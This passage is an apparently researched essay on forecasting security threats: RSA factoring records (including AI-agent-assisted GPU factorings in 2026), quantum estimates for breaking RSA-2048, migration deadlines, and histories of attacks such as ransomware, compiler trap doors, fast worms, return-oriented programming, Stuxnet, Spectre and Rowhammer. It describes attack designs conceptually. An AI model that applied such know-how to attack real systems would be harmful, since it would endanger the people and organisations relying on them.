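| RSA-129 | 426 | April 1994 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | about 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-160 | 530 | April 2003 | about 100 processors |
| RSA-200 | 663 | May 2005 | about 50 years of computer time |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | about 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
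| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 3, 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 19, 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

The team that factored RSA-250 used tens of thousands of machines around the world for a few months (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). They ran CADO-NFS, a free implementation of the number field sieve. Work on the software began in 2007, and Thome, one of its main developers, counted about 275,000 lines of code (2024, *Large-scale computations for PKC*).

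That record stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu, of the coding company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Scientific American first reported that he had seemingly used no AI. But Lu's technical account came out six days after the result, and according to kjfriedo's summary of it, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and optimise code that moved the computationally heavy parts of CADO-NFS onto graphics processors, and to tune and organise the runs. Sieving took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days. Lu put the equivalent cost at $414,000 and reckoned that he had made sieving about ten times cheaper than it is with the best public software.

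Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored the 896-bit number with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the same approach, in which Claude adapted existing factoring software for graphics processors. The job ran for ten days on up to 2,048 otherwise idle processors. According to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), Lu also factored RSA-270 in November, which at 895 bits is just short of the record.

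Neither man had a new algorithm. The formula implies that the 2020 software would have needed about 18,000 core-years to factor RSA-896. At an assumed two cents per core-hour, that comes to about $3 million, which a large company or an intelligence service could have spent in 2020. The public record of 829 bits showed the largest number that a few academics had found the time and machines to factor, so it was a poor guide to the largest number that somebody could factor. RSA had withdrawn its prizes in 2007, including $75,000 for RSA-896, so there was little reason to spend more.

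SciTechDaily quotes Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, as saying that regular records are necessary for updating advice on key sizes. The records help by testing the software and the formula. Anyone who uses them to choose a key size needs to add a large margin, because some attackers have more money than the record holders.

If factoring a 1,024-bit key takes 30 times the work of RSA-896, it would need about 900 GPU-years. That is five or six months on 2,048 processors, or about $28 million at the prices in Lu's account. The true cost could be higher, because the linear algebra needs fast connections between machines and is harder to divide among them. It could also be lower. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, and separately cut the cost of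 forging signatures with them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's view that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break such keys. By the definition used for hash functions, the attack is practical for a rich attacker, although nobody has publicly carried it out. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years.

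The effort needed to factor a key can fall quickly after a record, as it did for smaller, 512-bit keys. The 512-bit record of 1999 took an international team and a Cray supercomputer. In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, factored the 512-bit key that protected a Texas Instruments calculator, using one home computer for 73 days. By 2015 Luke Valenta, Heninger and colleagues could factor a 512-bit key in four hours with $75 of rented computing (*Factoring as a Service*).

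### How the key-size forecasts did

In *The Future of Integer Factorization* (1995), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Labs, estimated that factoring a 768-bit number would take 2 × 10^8 MIPS-years and a 1,024-bit number 3 × 10^11. He guessed that an open project could gather about 2 × 10^9 MIPS-years of computing in 2004, and between 10^11 and 10^13 in 2014. On those figures, 768 bits should have been possible by 2004 and 1,024 bits around 2014. The 768-bit factorization took until the end of 2009, and nobody has publicly done the 1,024-bit one.

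Odlyzko had assumed that a project could attract about 0.1 percent of the world's computing power, somewhat more than the share used to factor RSA-129. No project came close to that. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, or very roughly 3 × 10^7 MIPS-years, thousands of times less than he had allowed for 2014.

Richard Brent, in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000), extrapolated from the records themselves. If computing gets cheaper at a steady exponential rate, then the exponent of the affordable work rises by about the same amount every year. For the number field sieve, that exponent grows roughly with the cube root of the number of digits, D. So the cube root of the record should climb in a straight line, and Brent fitted one:

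year = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6

Applying his formula to the later records gives a simple test.

| Digits | Brent's line | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2006.0 | May 2005 |
| 232 (768 bits) | 2009.9 | December 2009 |
| 240 | 2010.9 | December 2019 |
| 250 | 2012.0 | February 2020 |
| 260 | 2013.1 | September 2026 |
| 270 (896 bits) | 2014.2 | September 2026 |
| 309 (1,024 bits) | 2018.1 | not yet |

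Brent's line was very accurate for almost ten years and predicted the 768-bit record to the month, but the next record came nine years later than the line implied. The reported efforts suggest that the formula for the algorithm still worked, but that the amount of computing people were willing to use had stopped following its earlier trend. The 2009 record took about 2,000 core-years and the 2020 record about 2,700, so teams were using only slightly more processor time, though on faster cores.

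Other forecasts about factoring 1,024-bit numbers were also too early. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) called 1,024 bits the next hurdle after a team factored a 307-digit number, which is almost as long. But that number had a special form that allowed a much faster version of the sieve. Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues, who factored RSA-768, wrote in 2010 that it was "not unreasonable" to expect an academic team to factor a 1,024-bit number within a decade. They advised people to stop using 1,024-bit keys within three to four years.

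Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul gave the most cautious figures in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They took the security of DES in 1982 as adequate for commercial use and asked how long an RSA key would need to be to match it in later years. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and that better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. Their table lists 1,024-bit keys as adequate only until about 2002, and 2,048-bit keys until about 2023.

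These dates are safety limits, so the lack of a public break does not by itself prove them wrong. A secret agency might have factored a 1,024-bit key years ago. But the assumption that better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months does look wrong. Over 25 years, that would have made factoring about 100,000 times easier, and published improvements fall far short of that. The date for 2,048-bit keys was very cautious, since the best public attack is still out of reach by a factor of tens of billions.

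All of these forecasts put the danger too early. Rivest's 1977 estimate put it far too late, and he made it when few people had worked on factoring. Forecasters today have as evidence decades of failed attempts to improve on the number field sieve, almost all by human mathematicians.

### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method uses the fact that when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N, the remainders eventually repeat. For N = 15 and a = 7, they run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

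For a large N, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can process a combination of many powers at once and use interference to find the period. If the period is odd or otherwise unhelpful, the attacker tries another a. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so longer keys don't add much protection.

The attack has therefore been complete on paper for 32 years, but nobody has built a quantum computer that can run it. The basic units of a quantum computer, qubits, make errors so often that a long computation would fail. Engineers have to spread each reliable *logical* qubit over many *physical* ones and correct errors constantly. Forecasts for this attack depend on how many physical qubits it needs and how many of good enough quality anybody can build.

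### Falling estimates for RSA-2048

In 2012 the usual estimate was about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå reduced it to 20 million in 2019, with a running time of eight hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error correction every microsecond.

In 2025, Gidney kept the same hardware assumptions and lowered the estimate to under one million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Most of the reduction came from three changes. He did the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces, following earlier work by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, which reduced the computation to about 1,400 logical qubits. He packed idle logical qubits more densely, and he used a less resource-intensive way to prepare the special quantum states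 that some operations consume. The new version partly trades time for qubits, running about twenty times longer.

Gidney judged that the saying "attacks always get better" had held for quantum factoring. But he wrote that, under his physical assumptions, he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum published a design, the Pinnacle Architecture, that needs fewer than 100,000 qubits. It assumes the same error rate and speed but uses a different family of error-correcting codes, which require connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Gidney's statement still holds under his assumptions, but anyone who took it as a limit without them would have been wrong within nine months.

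Another 2026 design, for computers that use individual atoms as qubits, needs even fewer qubits. Its main target is elliptic-curve cryptography, a common alternative to RSA that Shor's algorithm also breaks. It needs about 26,000 qubits to break a standard 256-bit curve in ten days, or fewer than 10,000 to do so in almost three years, so a qubit count means little without a running time. RSA-2048 is harder to break. Critics estimated that it would take 117 years on the smallest layout, and the designers objected that this estimate combined their smallest machine with a target they had not emphasised.

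Quantum computers have made very little progress at factoring in practice. In *Quantum Woof*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) list the factoring of 15 in 2001, of 21 in 2012, and a failed attempt at 35 in 2019. They are unimpressed by announcements that much larger numbers have been factored, up to 4,096 bits in 2025. Such demonstrations have generally relied on numbers chosen to be easy or on ordinary computers for most of the computation.

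The tiny numbers that quantum computers have factored so far are a fair reason to distrust headlines, but they are weak evidence about when a real attack will be possible. A machine without working error correction can factor almost nothing. Once error correction works at scale, the same machine could move quickly from tiny numbers to large ones, so there may be no long series of records like the one for ordinary computers. Better measures of progress are the error rate and whether adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable. Google demonstrated that improvement in reliability in 2024 on a chip of about 100 qubits.

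### What experts expect

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that advises the financial industry, has published a survey of quantum experts since 2019. In it, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani ask how likely it is that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours will exist in 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Experts choose from ranges such as "less than 5 percent" or "about 50 percent", so the report gives two averages, one using the low end of each range and one using the high end.

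| Survey | Experts | Average chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 17 to 31 percent |
| 2024 | 32 | 19 to 34 percent |
| 2025 | 26 | 28 to 49 percent |

The jump in 2025 followed Gidney's new estimate and progress in error correction, so the experts may really have changed their minds. But the panel also shrank and its membership changes, which could move the average of 26 answers by several points. The respondents mostly work on quantum computing, so they know the engineering well but may be too hopeful about their own field. Hardly any of these forecasts have come due. In 2019 most of the 22 experts gave a very low chance to a machine within five years, and they were right, but this was easier to forecast than the later dates.

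### Deadlines and stored traffic

Governments have set deadlines although experts still disagree. NIST's final transition report, from October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?*. NIST had proposed the same years in a 2024 draft. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants the most important systems moved to post-quantum cryptography by 2031 and everything moved by 2035. The European Union's roadmap asks for high-risk systems to be moved by the end of 2030. Google set itself a deadline of 2029.

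Gidney supported the NIST dates because he preferred security that does not depend on progress being slow, not because he expected a large enough quantum computer by 2030. RSA's replacements also carry some risk because they are newer. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that the lattice attack Anthropic shared in November 2026 concerned these replacements and did not affect RSA.

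Browser makers could wait to drop SHA-1 until forging a certificate was nearly affordable, because a forged certificate is useless once browsers stop accepting SHA-1. Defenders have less time to replace encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now, store it cheaply and decrypt it once a machine can break the encryption. No later update can protect the recorded copy.

Eisele gives the example of a company that sends a confidential design to a manufacturer every Friday. AES encrypts the design, and RSA encrypts the AES key sent with it. Each design has to stay secret for ten years. Suppose the company replaces RSA at the end of 2030, and in 2038 somebody builds a quantum computer that can break RSA. Although the company switched eight years early, an attacker who saved the files could read every design sent in 2029 and 2030 before its ten years were up.

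Mosca's rule is to add the years the data must stay secret to the years the switch will take. If the sum exceeds the years until the machine arrives, some of the data is already exposed. In December 2026, the company has ten years of secrecy to protect and a four-year switch to make, so it would need confidence that no such machine will exist before the end of 2040. The experts' average probability that one will exist within ten years is already far too high for that.

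The survey covers only whether a machine will exist. The risk to a particular file is lower, because someone must also have recorded it, and breaking each key would occupy a machine of Gidney's design for most of a week. That makes targets like the manufacturer's more attractive, since one long-lived RSA key decrypts years of files. Most web connections now use a fresh key for every session, so an attacker would have to break each one separately.

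## Case histories of published attacks that adversaries took up

A forecaster can calculate how much more computing power an attacker needs for factoring. Most attacks on working systems depend on things that are harder to estimate, such as whether attackers have a motive or a way to collect a ransom. Five well-known attack ideas that researchers published or demonstrated between 1974 and 2007 took from five months to 41 years to reach real victims.

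### Extortion by encryption (1996 to 2013)

The crime predates the research on it. In 1989 someone mailed out floppy disks with a program, the AIDS Information Trojan, that supposedly assessed the user's risk of catching AIDS. After 90 restarts it scrambled the computer and demanded a licence fee. According to slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences, the fee was payable to a post office box in Panama, the program encrypted only the names of files, and victims could recover the keys from the program.

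Young and Yung's *Cryptovirology* (1996) removed that last weakness with public-key encryption. The attacker puts a public key in the virus and keeps the matching private key. On each machine, the virus generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy. The victim sends the attacker the encrypted key and a ransom, and gets the decrypted key back. Anyone who takes the virus apart finds only the public key, and a victim who pays gets a key that is useless to other victims. Young and Yung built a working version for the Macintosh that was under 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

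CryptoLocker used essentially this scheme in 2013. According to SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware*, it spread by email and demanded $400 in Bitcoin. Young and Yung were right about the encryption, and right that a victim with a good backup need not pay. In 1996, when electronic money was barely in use, they also saw that it would make the attack more profitable.

They were less accurate about how the business would work. They pictured the victim telephoning the attacker, and the virus holding electronic money already on the victim's disk until the owner gave up half. They thought the main lesson for defenders was to restrict and audit access to cryptographic tools, but every major operating system now includes such tools, and ransomware uses them.

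The main thing missing was a way to collect payment. In *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (2017), Young and Yung recall critics who insisted that no victim would pay. Criminals tried the public-key method on a small scale from 2006, with a program called Gpcode. In 2012 the makers of Reveton, which locked the screen and posed as the police, collected "fines" through prepaid vouchers. CryptoLocker accepted both vouchers and Bitcoin, so Bitcoin was not strictly necessary, but Bitcoin made large payments across borders much easier. CryptoLocker's operators could also spread it from a network of already infected computers, which Young and Yung's virus would have had to build for itself.

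### Attacks through the tools that build software (1974 to 2015)

A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into the binary code a computer runs. If an attacker hides a *trap door* (a secret way in) in a system's binary code, compiling the system again from clean source removes it. Two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, studied the security of Multics, an operating system that many users shared. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), described a trap door in the compiler itself, which would put the hidden code back every time someone compiled the system.

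They also tested whether a manufacturer would distribute a trap door without noticing. Karger and Schell (2002) recount in *Thirty Years Later* that they planted one in the copy of Multics that developers at MIT worked on. It was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, even though the report contained a hint.

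Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built the compiler version and described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He made two changes to a compiler:

- When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that opened any account.
- When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both changes again.

Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code so that it looked clean. Every compiler that the doctored one built from that source still produced a doctored login program. Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify, and Karger and Schell later sent him a copy.

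jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, points to a virus of 2009 as an early real case. It altered a library belonging to the programming tool Delphi, so that every program a developer compiled carried the virus, but it did little except spread. XcodeGhost was more serious. In 2015 someone put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers used them because downloads from Apple were slow. The apps they built, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, sent information about users' phones to the attacker's server, and Apple's reviewers let them through.

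In 2020, according to the US government, Russian spies used the build system of the software company SolarWinds to alter Orion, a network management product. When the system started to build Orion, their malware swapped in an altered source file, then put the original back afterwards. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered version. The spies went on to break into roughly a hundred companies and nine federal agencies.

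Karger and Schell had expected foreign spies to favour planted software and commercial attackers to follow. Thompson was also right to warn that clean source code proves little, since SolarWinds' stored source code was clean. These attackers didn't need his self-copying compiler, because someone who can keep getting into the build system can alter each new version.

In 1974, during the Cold War, adversaries had the motive for such an attack but lacked the connectivity. Multics ran at only a few dozen sites, and an attacker needed an account on a particular development machine. By 2020, a spy could reach a company's build system from another continent, and the company's updates would carry the altered code to thousands of networks.

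### Very fast worms (2002 to 2003)

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in a day. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted its spread with the equation for an epidemic:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here, a is the share of vulnerable machines that are already infected, and K is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. For Code Red, K was about 1.8, so the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 23 minutes.

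The three researchers then looked for ways a worm could spread faster. Its author could prepare a *hit-list* of at least 10,000 likely victims to get past the slow early stage of the spread. The copies could also divide up the internet's addresses so that they did not keep trying the same ones. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, where each copy tried 100 addresses a second, such a worm infected almost all of them in about 15 minutes. The researchers calculated that a worm with a list of nearly every vulnerable machine might take less than 30 seconds. Staniford (2001), in *Flash Worms*, had already told a mailing list to expect something of this kind "in the next year or two".

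Slammer appeared 17 months after that message and five months after the paper. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000, within ten minutes. At that doubling time, the epidemic equation gives 90 percent in under three minutes. The worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks it needed to spread.

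The researchers were therefore right about the speed and the date, and right that no human could respond in time, but mostly wrong about the method. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues reported no sign of a hit-list. Slammer picked addresses at random, with a number generator so faulty that many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. It was fast because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which a machine could send without waiting for a reply. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, 40 times as many as in the simulation. The 2002 paper did mention that a worm could scan as fast as its connection allowed, but its simulated worms scanned far more slowly.

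In August 2002, the idea still needed a suitable flaw and code to exploit it. Microsoft had patched the flaw in July, and the researcher David Litchfield published demonstration code for it at a conference that August. Litchfield (2003) recognised parts of his code in the worm. He reckoned it had saved the worm's author only about 20 minutes, because whoever wrote the rest clearly knew how to write such an exploit. The worm carried nothing designed to do damage, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

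### Turning a program's own code against it (1997 to about 2010)

Many attacks begin with a *buffer overflow*. A program copies input into a space in memory that is too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring data, including the address of the instruction to run next. In the simplest version, the attacker's input contains code, and the new address points to it. Defenders responded by marking the stack, the area of memory that holds this input, as data that the processor must not run.

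A programmer known as Solar Designer maintained such a defence for Linux, and in August 1997 he published a way around it in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*. He pointed the overwritten address at a function already in memory that opens a command prompt, so the attacker no longer had to supply any code. In the same message he released a fix, which moved the shared functions to addresses that an attacker could not easily write. He admitted that someone might still find a way around the fix but thought it would get "quite complicated". Within months he confirmed that his patch could be bypassed, though he still recommended it because it slowed attackers down.

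*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker could do without whole functions, because ordinary programs contain enough short instruction sequences to string together into any computation. *Return-Oriented Programming* (Shacham, 2008) lists the earlier steps: researchers found more ways to redirect a program in 1999, chained several functions together in 2001, and used short fragments of existing code in 2005.

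Criminals and spies had little use for Shacham's technique while ordinary injected code still worked. Windows gained protection against running data as code in 2004, but many programs did not turn it on for years. By 2010, attackers were using Shacham's technique against Adobe's PDF reader. In January 2012 Ars Technica's *New Microsoft security defense to take aim at potent exploit technique* reported that it was increasingly common in real attacks because it could get past an earlier defence. WeLiveSecurity's *Windows exploitation in 2013* (2014) found attackers using it in zero-day attacks. By then Microsoft had begun loading programs at random addresses, so attackers looked for code fragments in files that still loaded at fixed addresses, such as a Microsoft Office library.

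Solar Designer underestimated how far others would take his method. Shacham's claim about its power has held up. Attackers lacked only a reason to use it, and defenders gave them one by making the easier attack fail.

### Breaking machines through their controls (2007 to about 2010)

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator in an experiment called the Aurora test. A generator connected to a power grid has to turn in step with it. The engineers reprogrammed a digital relay, a device that normally protects the generator, to disconnect it briefly and reconnect it once it had drifted out of step. Each time it reconnected, the grid wrenched its heavy shaft back into step. The generator soon shook and poured out smoke, and a video of the test appeared on television that September.

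Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in June 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, and it probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges, mostly around the end of 2009. In December 2015, intruders took over control screens at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, malware that operated the switches by itself blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

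The Aurora test showed that commands alone can destroy machinery, but it was a poor guide to the form later attacks would take. No well-known attack has wrecked a generator the way the test did, and Ukrainian engineers restored power by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. Still, the 2016 attackers also tried to disable protective relays, perhaps so that equipment would be damaged when the power came back.

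Criminals can rarely make money by destroying a centrifuge, so the attack came only once a government had a motive to carry it out. Stuxnet's makers also had to design it for one particular plant, Natanz, so they needed to know which controllers the plant used and how its centrifuges would fail.

### From five months to four decades

| Attack | Idea | First serious use | Lag | Missing ingredient |
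|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast worms | August 2002 | January 2003 | 5 months | a suitable flaw and code for it |
| Physical damage | March 2007 | about the end of 2009 | nearly 3 years | a state's motive and a tailored tool |
| Reuse of a program's code | 1997 | about 2010 | 13 years | a motive, once defences spread |
| Extortion by encryption | 1996 | 2013 | 17 years | payment |
| Attacks through build tools | 1974 | 2015 | 41 years | connectivity |

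Different dates would change most of these lags. Counting to Gpcode would shorten the lag for extortion to ten years, and counting from Shacham's 2007 paper would shorten the one for code reuse to about three. Chosen-prefix collisions in MD5, which appeared in Flame after about five years, would fall in the middle of the table. No reasonable choice of dates makes the five lags similar, so their average would be a poor guide to the next idea. Forecasters would probably do better to ask what an attack still lacks and whether anyone is about to supply it.

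### Copying published code

Shared code is better evidence that attackers read the research than similar ideas are. In 2013 Dan Guido, head of the security firm Trail of Bits, examined 18 exploits from the 20 leading crime kits, packages that criminals use to infect computers in bulk. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports that he traced the crucial code in all 18 to a researcher's release, a security company's blog post or an espionage campaign.

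The kits' authors improved little on what they copied. Eight of the exploits worked only on Windows XP, by then 12 years old, and nine relied on flaws in Java. The only one that worked on every version of Windows came from Duqu, espionage malware that researchers had publicly analysed in 2011. Guido found most of the exploits unreliable and badly written. HD Moore of the security company Rapid7 said kit authors had competed five years earlier to offer unique exploits but no longer had an economic reason to write their own.

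So how much publication helps attackers depends on their skill. It saved Slammer's author 20 minutes, while the crime kits' developers might have had no exploit without it. However, Guido's sample covers one type of crime at one time, and he said that the more capable espionage groups wrote their own exploits.

Later research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute tried to measure how publishing exploit code affects defenders. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that exploit code became public before the patch about a third of the time. In those cases, attackers spent 98 days using the exploit against more machines than defenders were fixing. The researchers found little evidence that early release led defenders to patch faster or detect attacks sooner.

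The same research found that flaws with both public exploit code and known attacks were exploited 15 times as much as other flaws. This is weak evidence that publication causes attacks, because the first group contains only flaws that somebody had attacked and would show more exploitation even if publication had no effect. Researchers are also more likely to write exploits for popular programs, which criminals would attack anyway. The 98-day figure is more informative, but it is also observational, and flaws that become public before a patch may be harder to fix for other reasons.

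Most published exploit code leads to no known attack. Public code existed for 6.5 percent of vulnerabilities, and one in five of those (1.3 percent of all vulnerabilities) also had recorded exploitation. About two-thirds of the exploitation observed inside companies involved flaws with no known public code, although many of those attacks did not require any.

After Slammer, Litchfield wondered whether to stop publishing demonstrations. A week later, Fisher (2003) reported in *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* that Litchfield had decided to continue, encouraged by hundreds of emails. Slammer is weak evidence for or against publishing demonstrations, because the patch had been available for six months and the worm's author hardly needed Litchfield's code. The Kenna and Cyentia results, however, give researchers a good reason to wait for a patch before publishing working code.

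### What case histories cannot show

All five ideas are famous because adversaries used them, so the list leaves out the failures and cannot show how often adversaries use published attacks. Five successes would be one in ten if researchers published 50 ideas of similar quality in those years, or one in a thousand if they published 5,000. Even the successful papers contain much that no well-known attacker has used. Young and Yung also designed a virus whose copies on many machines would each hold one piece of the key, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver described worms that would pass quietly between web servers and browsers.

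Bentham's Gaze recommends reading attack papers as case studies, and a case study can examine several related cases in similar ways. To compare cases fairly, a researcher would choose them before looking at their outcomes. For example, the researcher could take every attack presented at the 1996 conference where Young and Yung spoke and check which ones adversaries had used by 2026.

Slow cases are also the last to enter such a list. In 2005 it would have contained only Slammer, with an average lag of five months. Statisticians call this bias *right-censoring*. It arises because nobody has watched the recent ideas long enough to see which ones adversaries will take up late.

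Secret use, by contrast, can make the lags look longer than they were. The table gives the first publicly known use, and the true first use may have been years earlier. SolarWinds' customers installed the altered updates for about nine months before anyone noticed. An intelligence service could have used Karger and Schell's compiler trick in 1980 without leaving any public record.

Deciding that an attack is "the same idea" as an earlier paper also takes hindsight. Stuxnet's makers cannot have got the idea from the Aurora test, though Stuxnet looks like a follow-up to it, because they had registered some of its control servers by 2005, before the test took place. The missing ingredients are also easier to see afterwards. Young and Yung mentioned electronic money in advance, but nobody in 1974 expected online software updates.

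The Witty worm, which attacked security software in March 2004, was mistakenly thought for years to have used a hit-list, the prepared list of vulnerable machines described in the 2002 paper. Researchers concluded this because the worm infected so many machines in its first seconds, many of them at addresses belonging to one US Army base. A decade later, Errata Security's *Witty Worm* (2014) argued from the worm's own packets that there had been no list. Each newly infected machine padded the worm with leftover bytes from its own memory, and later copies carried those bytes along. A list of a hundred machines should have produced about a hundred different paddings, but the recorded traffic contained only two. The Army's machines were infected so quickly because they were monitoring traffic for huge blocks of addresses, and a packet sent to any of those addresses could infect them.

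## Working attacks that adversaries leave unused, and why

Some working attacks alarm experts when researchers demonstrate them but hardly ever appear in crime reports. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on processors, memory chips, cars, medical implants and machine learning systems, some more than ten years ago. These attacks help balance the case histories, which covered only attacks that adversaries adopted.

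### Reading secrets out of a processor

Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can measure how long different addresses take to load and use the timings to recover secrets that the processor read while working ahead. In January 2018 researchers published two attacks that do this, Meltdown and Spectre, which together affected almost every computer in use.

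Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, recalled that the attacks seemed "pretty catastrophic at the time", and that the fixes did too, because they slowed computers down. A month after the announcement, the testing organisation AV-Test listed almost 140 files related to the flaws, and some news reports took them for malware. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked some of them up and found names such as "Spectre.exe" and "MeltdownTest.exe". These files also lacked the disguises that real malware usually carries. He doubted there would ever be much malware using either attack, because reading memory does not let an attacker run code or open stored files. He said he could be wrong if somebody combined the attacks with another flaw, or used them against a carefully chosen target.

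A year later DeBeck (2019), writing for IBM, described a "paradigm shift" in hardware security and said attackers were searching for ways to use the flaws. So far Grooten's forecast has been more accurate. *Meltdown and Spectre Explained*, an undated page from the hosting company phoenixNAP, lists no confirmed case of real-world exploitation. Working Spectre exploits were available to attackers by early 2021, when a researcher found some on a public malware-scanning site. They had apparently leaked from a commercial toolkit for security testers, and no known attack followed.

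Grooten's reasoning was weaker than his forecast. He cited Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a web server's memory, as an attack that criminals had hardly used. But criminals will read memory if they can do it quickly over the internet. In April 2014, a student used Heartbleed to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. In 2023, the LockBit ransomware gang used another memory leak, CitrixBleed, to take over logged-in sessions at Boeing and other companies.

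Spectre usually requires the attacker to have code running on the victim's machine, and it can be very slow. In August 2026 researchers used it to steal a login token from another customer's program on Cloudflare's shared servers, at up to 12 bits a second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). At that speed, stealing a 300-character token would take over three minutes, but reading a gigabyte of memory would take 21 years, so the attacker has to know where to look. Cloudflare says it has blocked the attack.

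Two other attacks from 2026 are more powerful. One uses interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause to handle something else, to get past the protections on Intel and AMD chips. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that the attack read protected memory with 92 percent accuracy from an ordinary user account, with all current defences against that type of Spectre attack turned on. The other, Branch Target Reuse, affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips. Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that it targets the compilers that browsers and operating systems use to translate code as the code runs. Underhill's *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (2026) reports that Branch Target Reuse can obtain the scrambled form of a Linux administrator's password, though the attacker still has to guess the password that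 produced it.

A criminal who can run code on somebody's laptop can usually copy the files and the browser's saved passwords without Spectre. Spectre is most useful to attackers where strangers share a machine, as in a data centre, or where a browser runs a website's code in a sealed-off compartment. Defenders have also started to weigh how much Spectre adds in each setting. In 2025 Ubuntu, a version of Linux, dropped Spectre protections from its software for computing on graphics chips, for a speed gain of up to 20 percent, but kept them in the core of the operating system.

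### Flipping bits in memory

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows so close together that repeatedly reading one row can disturb the next. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel flipped bits this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. They thought the effect, now known as Rowhammer, might with some engineering allow an attacker to take control of a computer. Nine months later, Google researchers used it to take control of a Linux laptop.

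Memory makers added protections, and researchers kept getting around them. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google took control of a computer with newer DDR5 memory in under two minutes. The same year, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, and a single flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. In 2026 other teams used flipped bits on graphics cards to take over the computers containing them.

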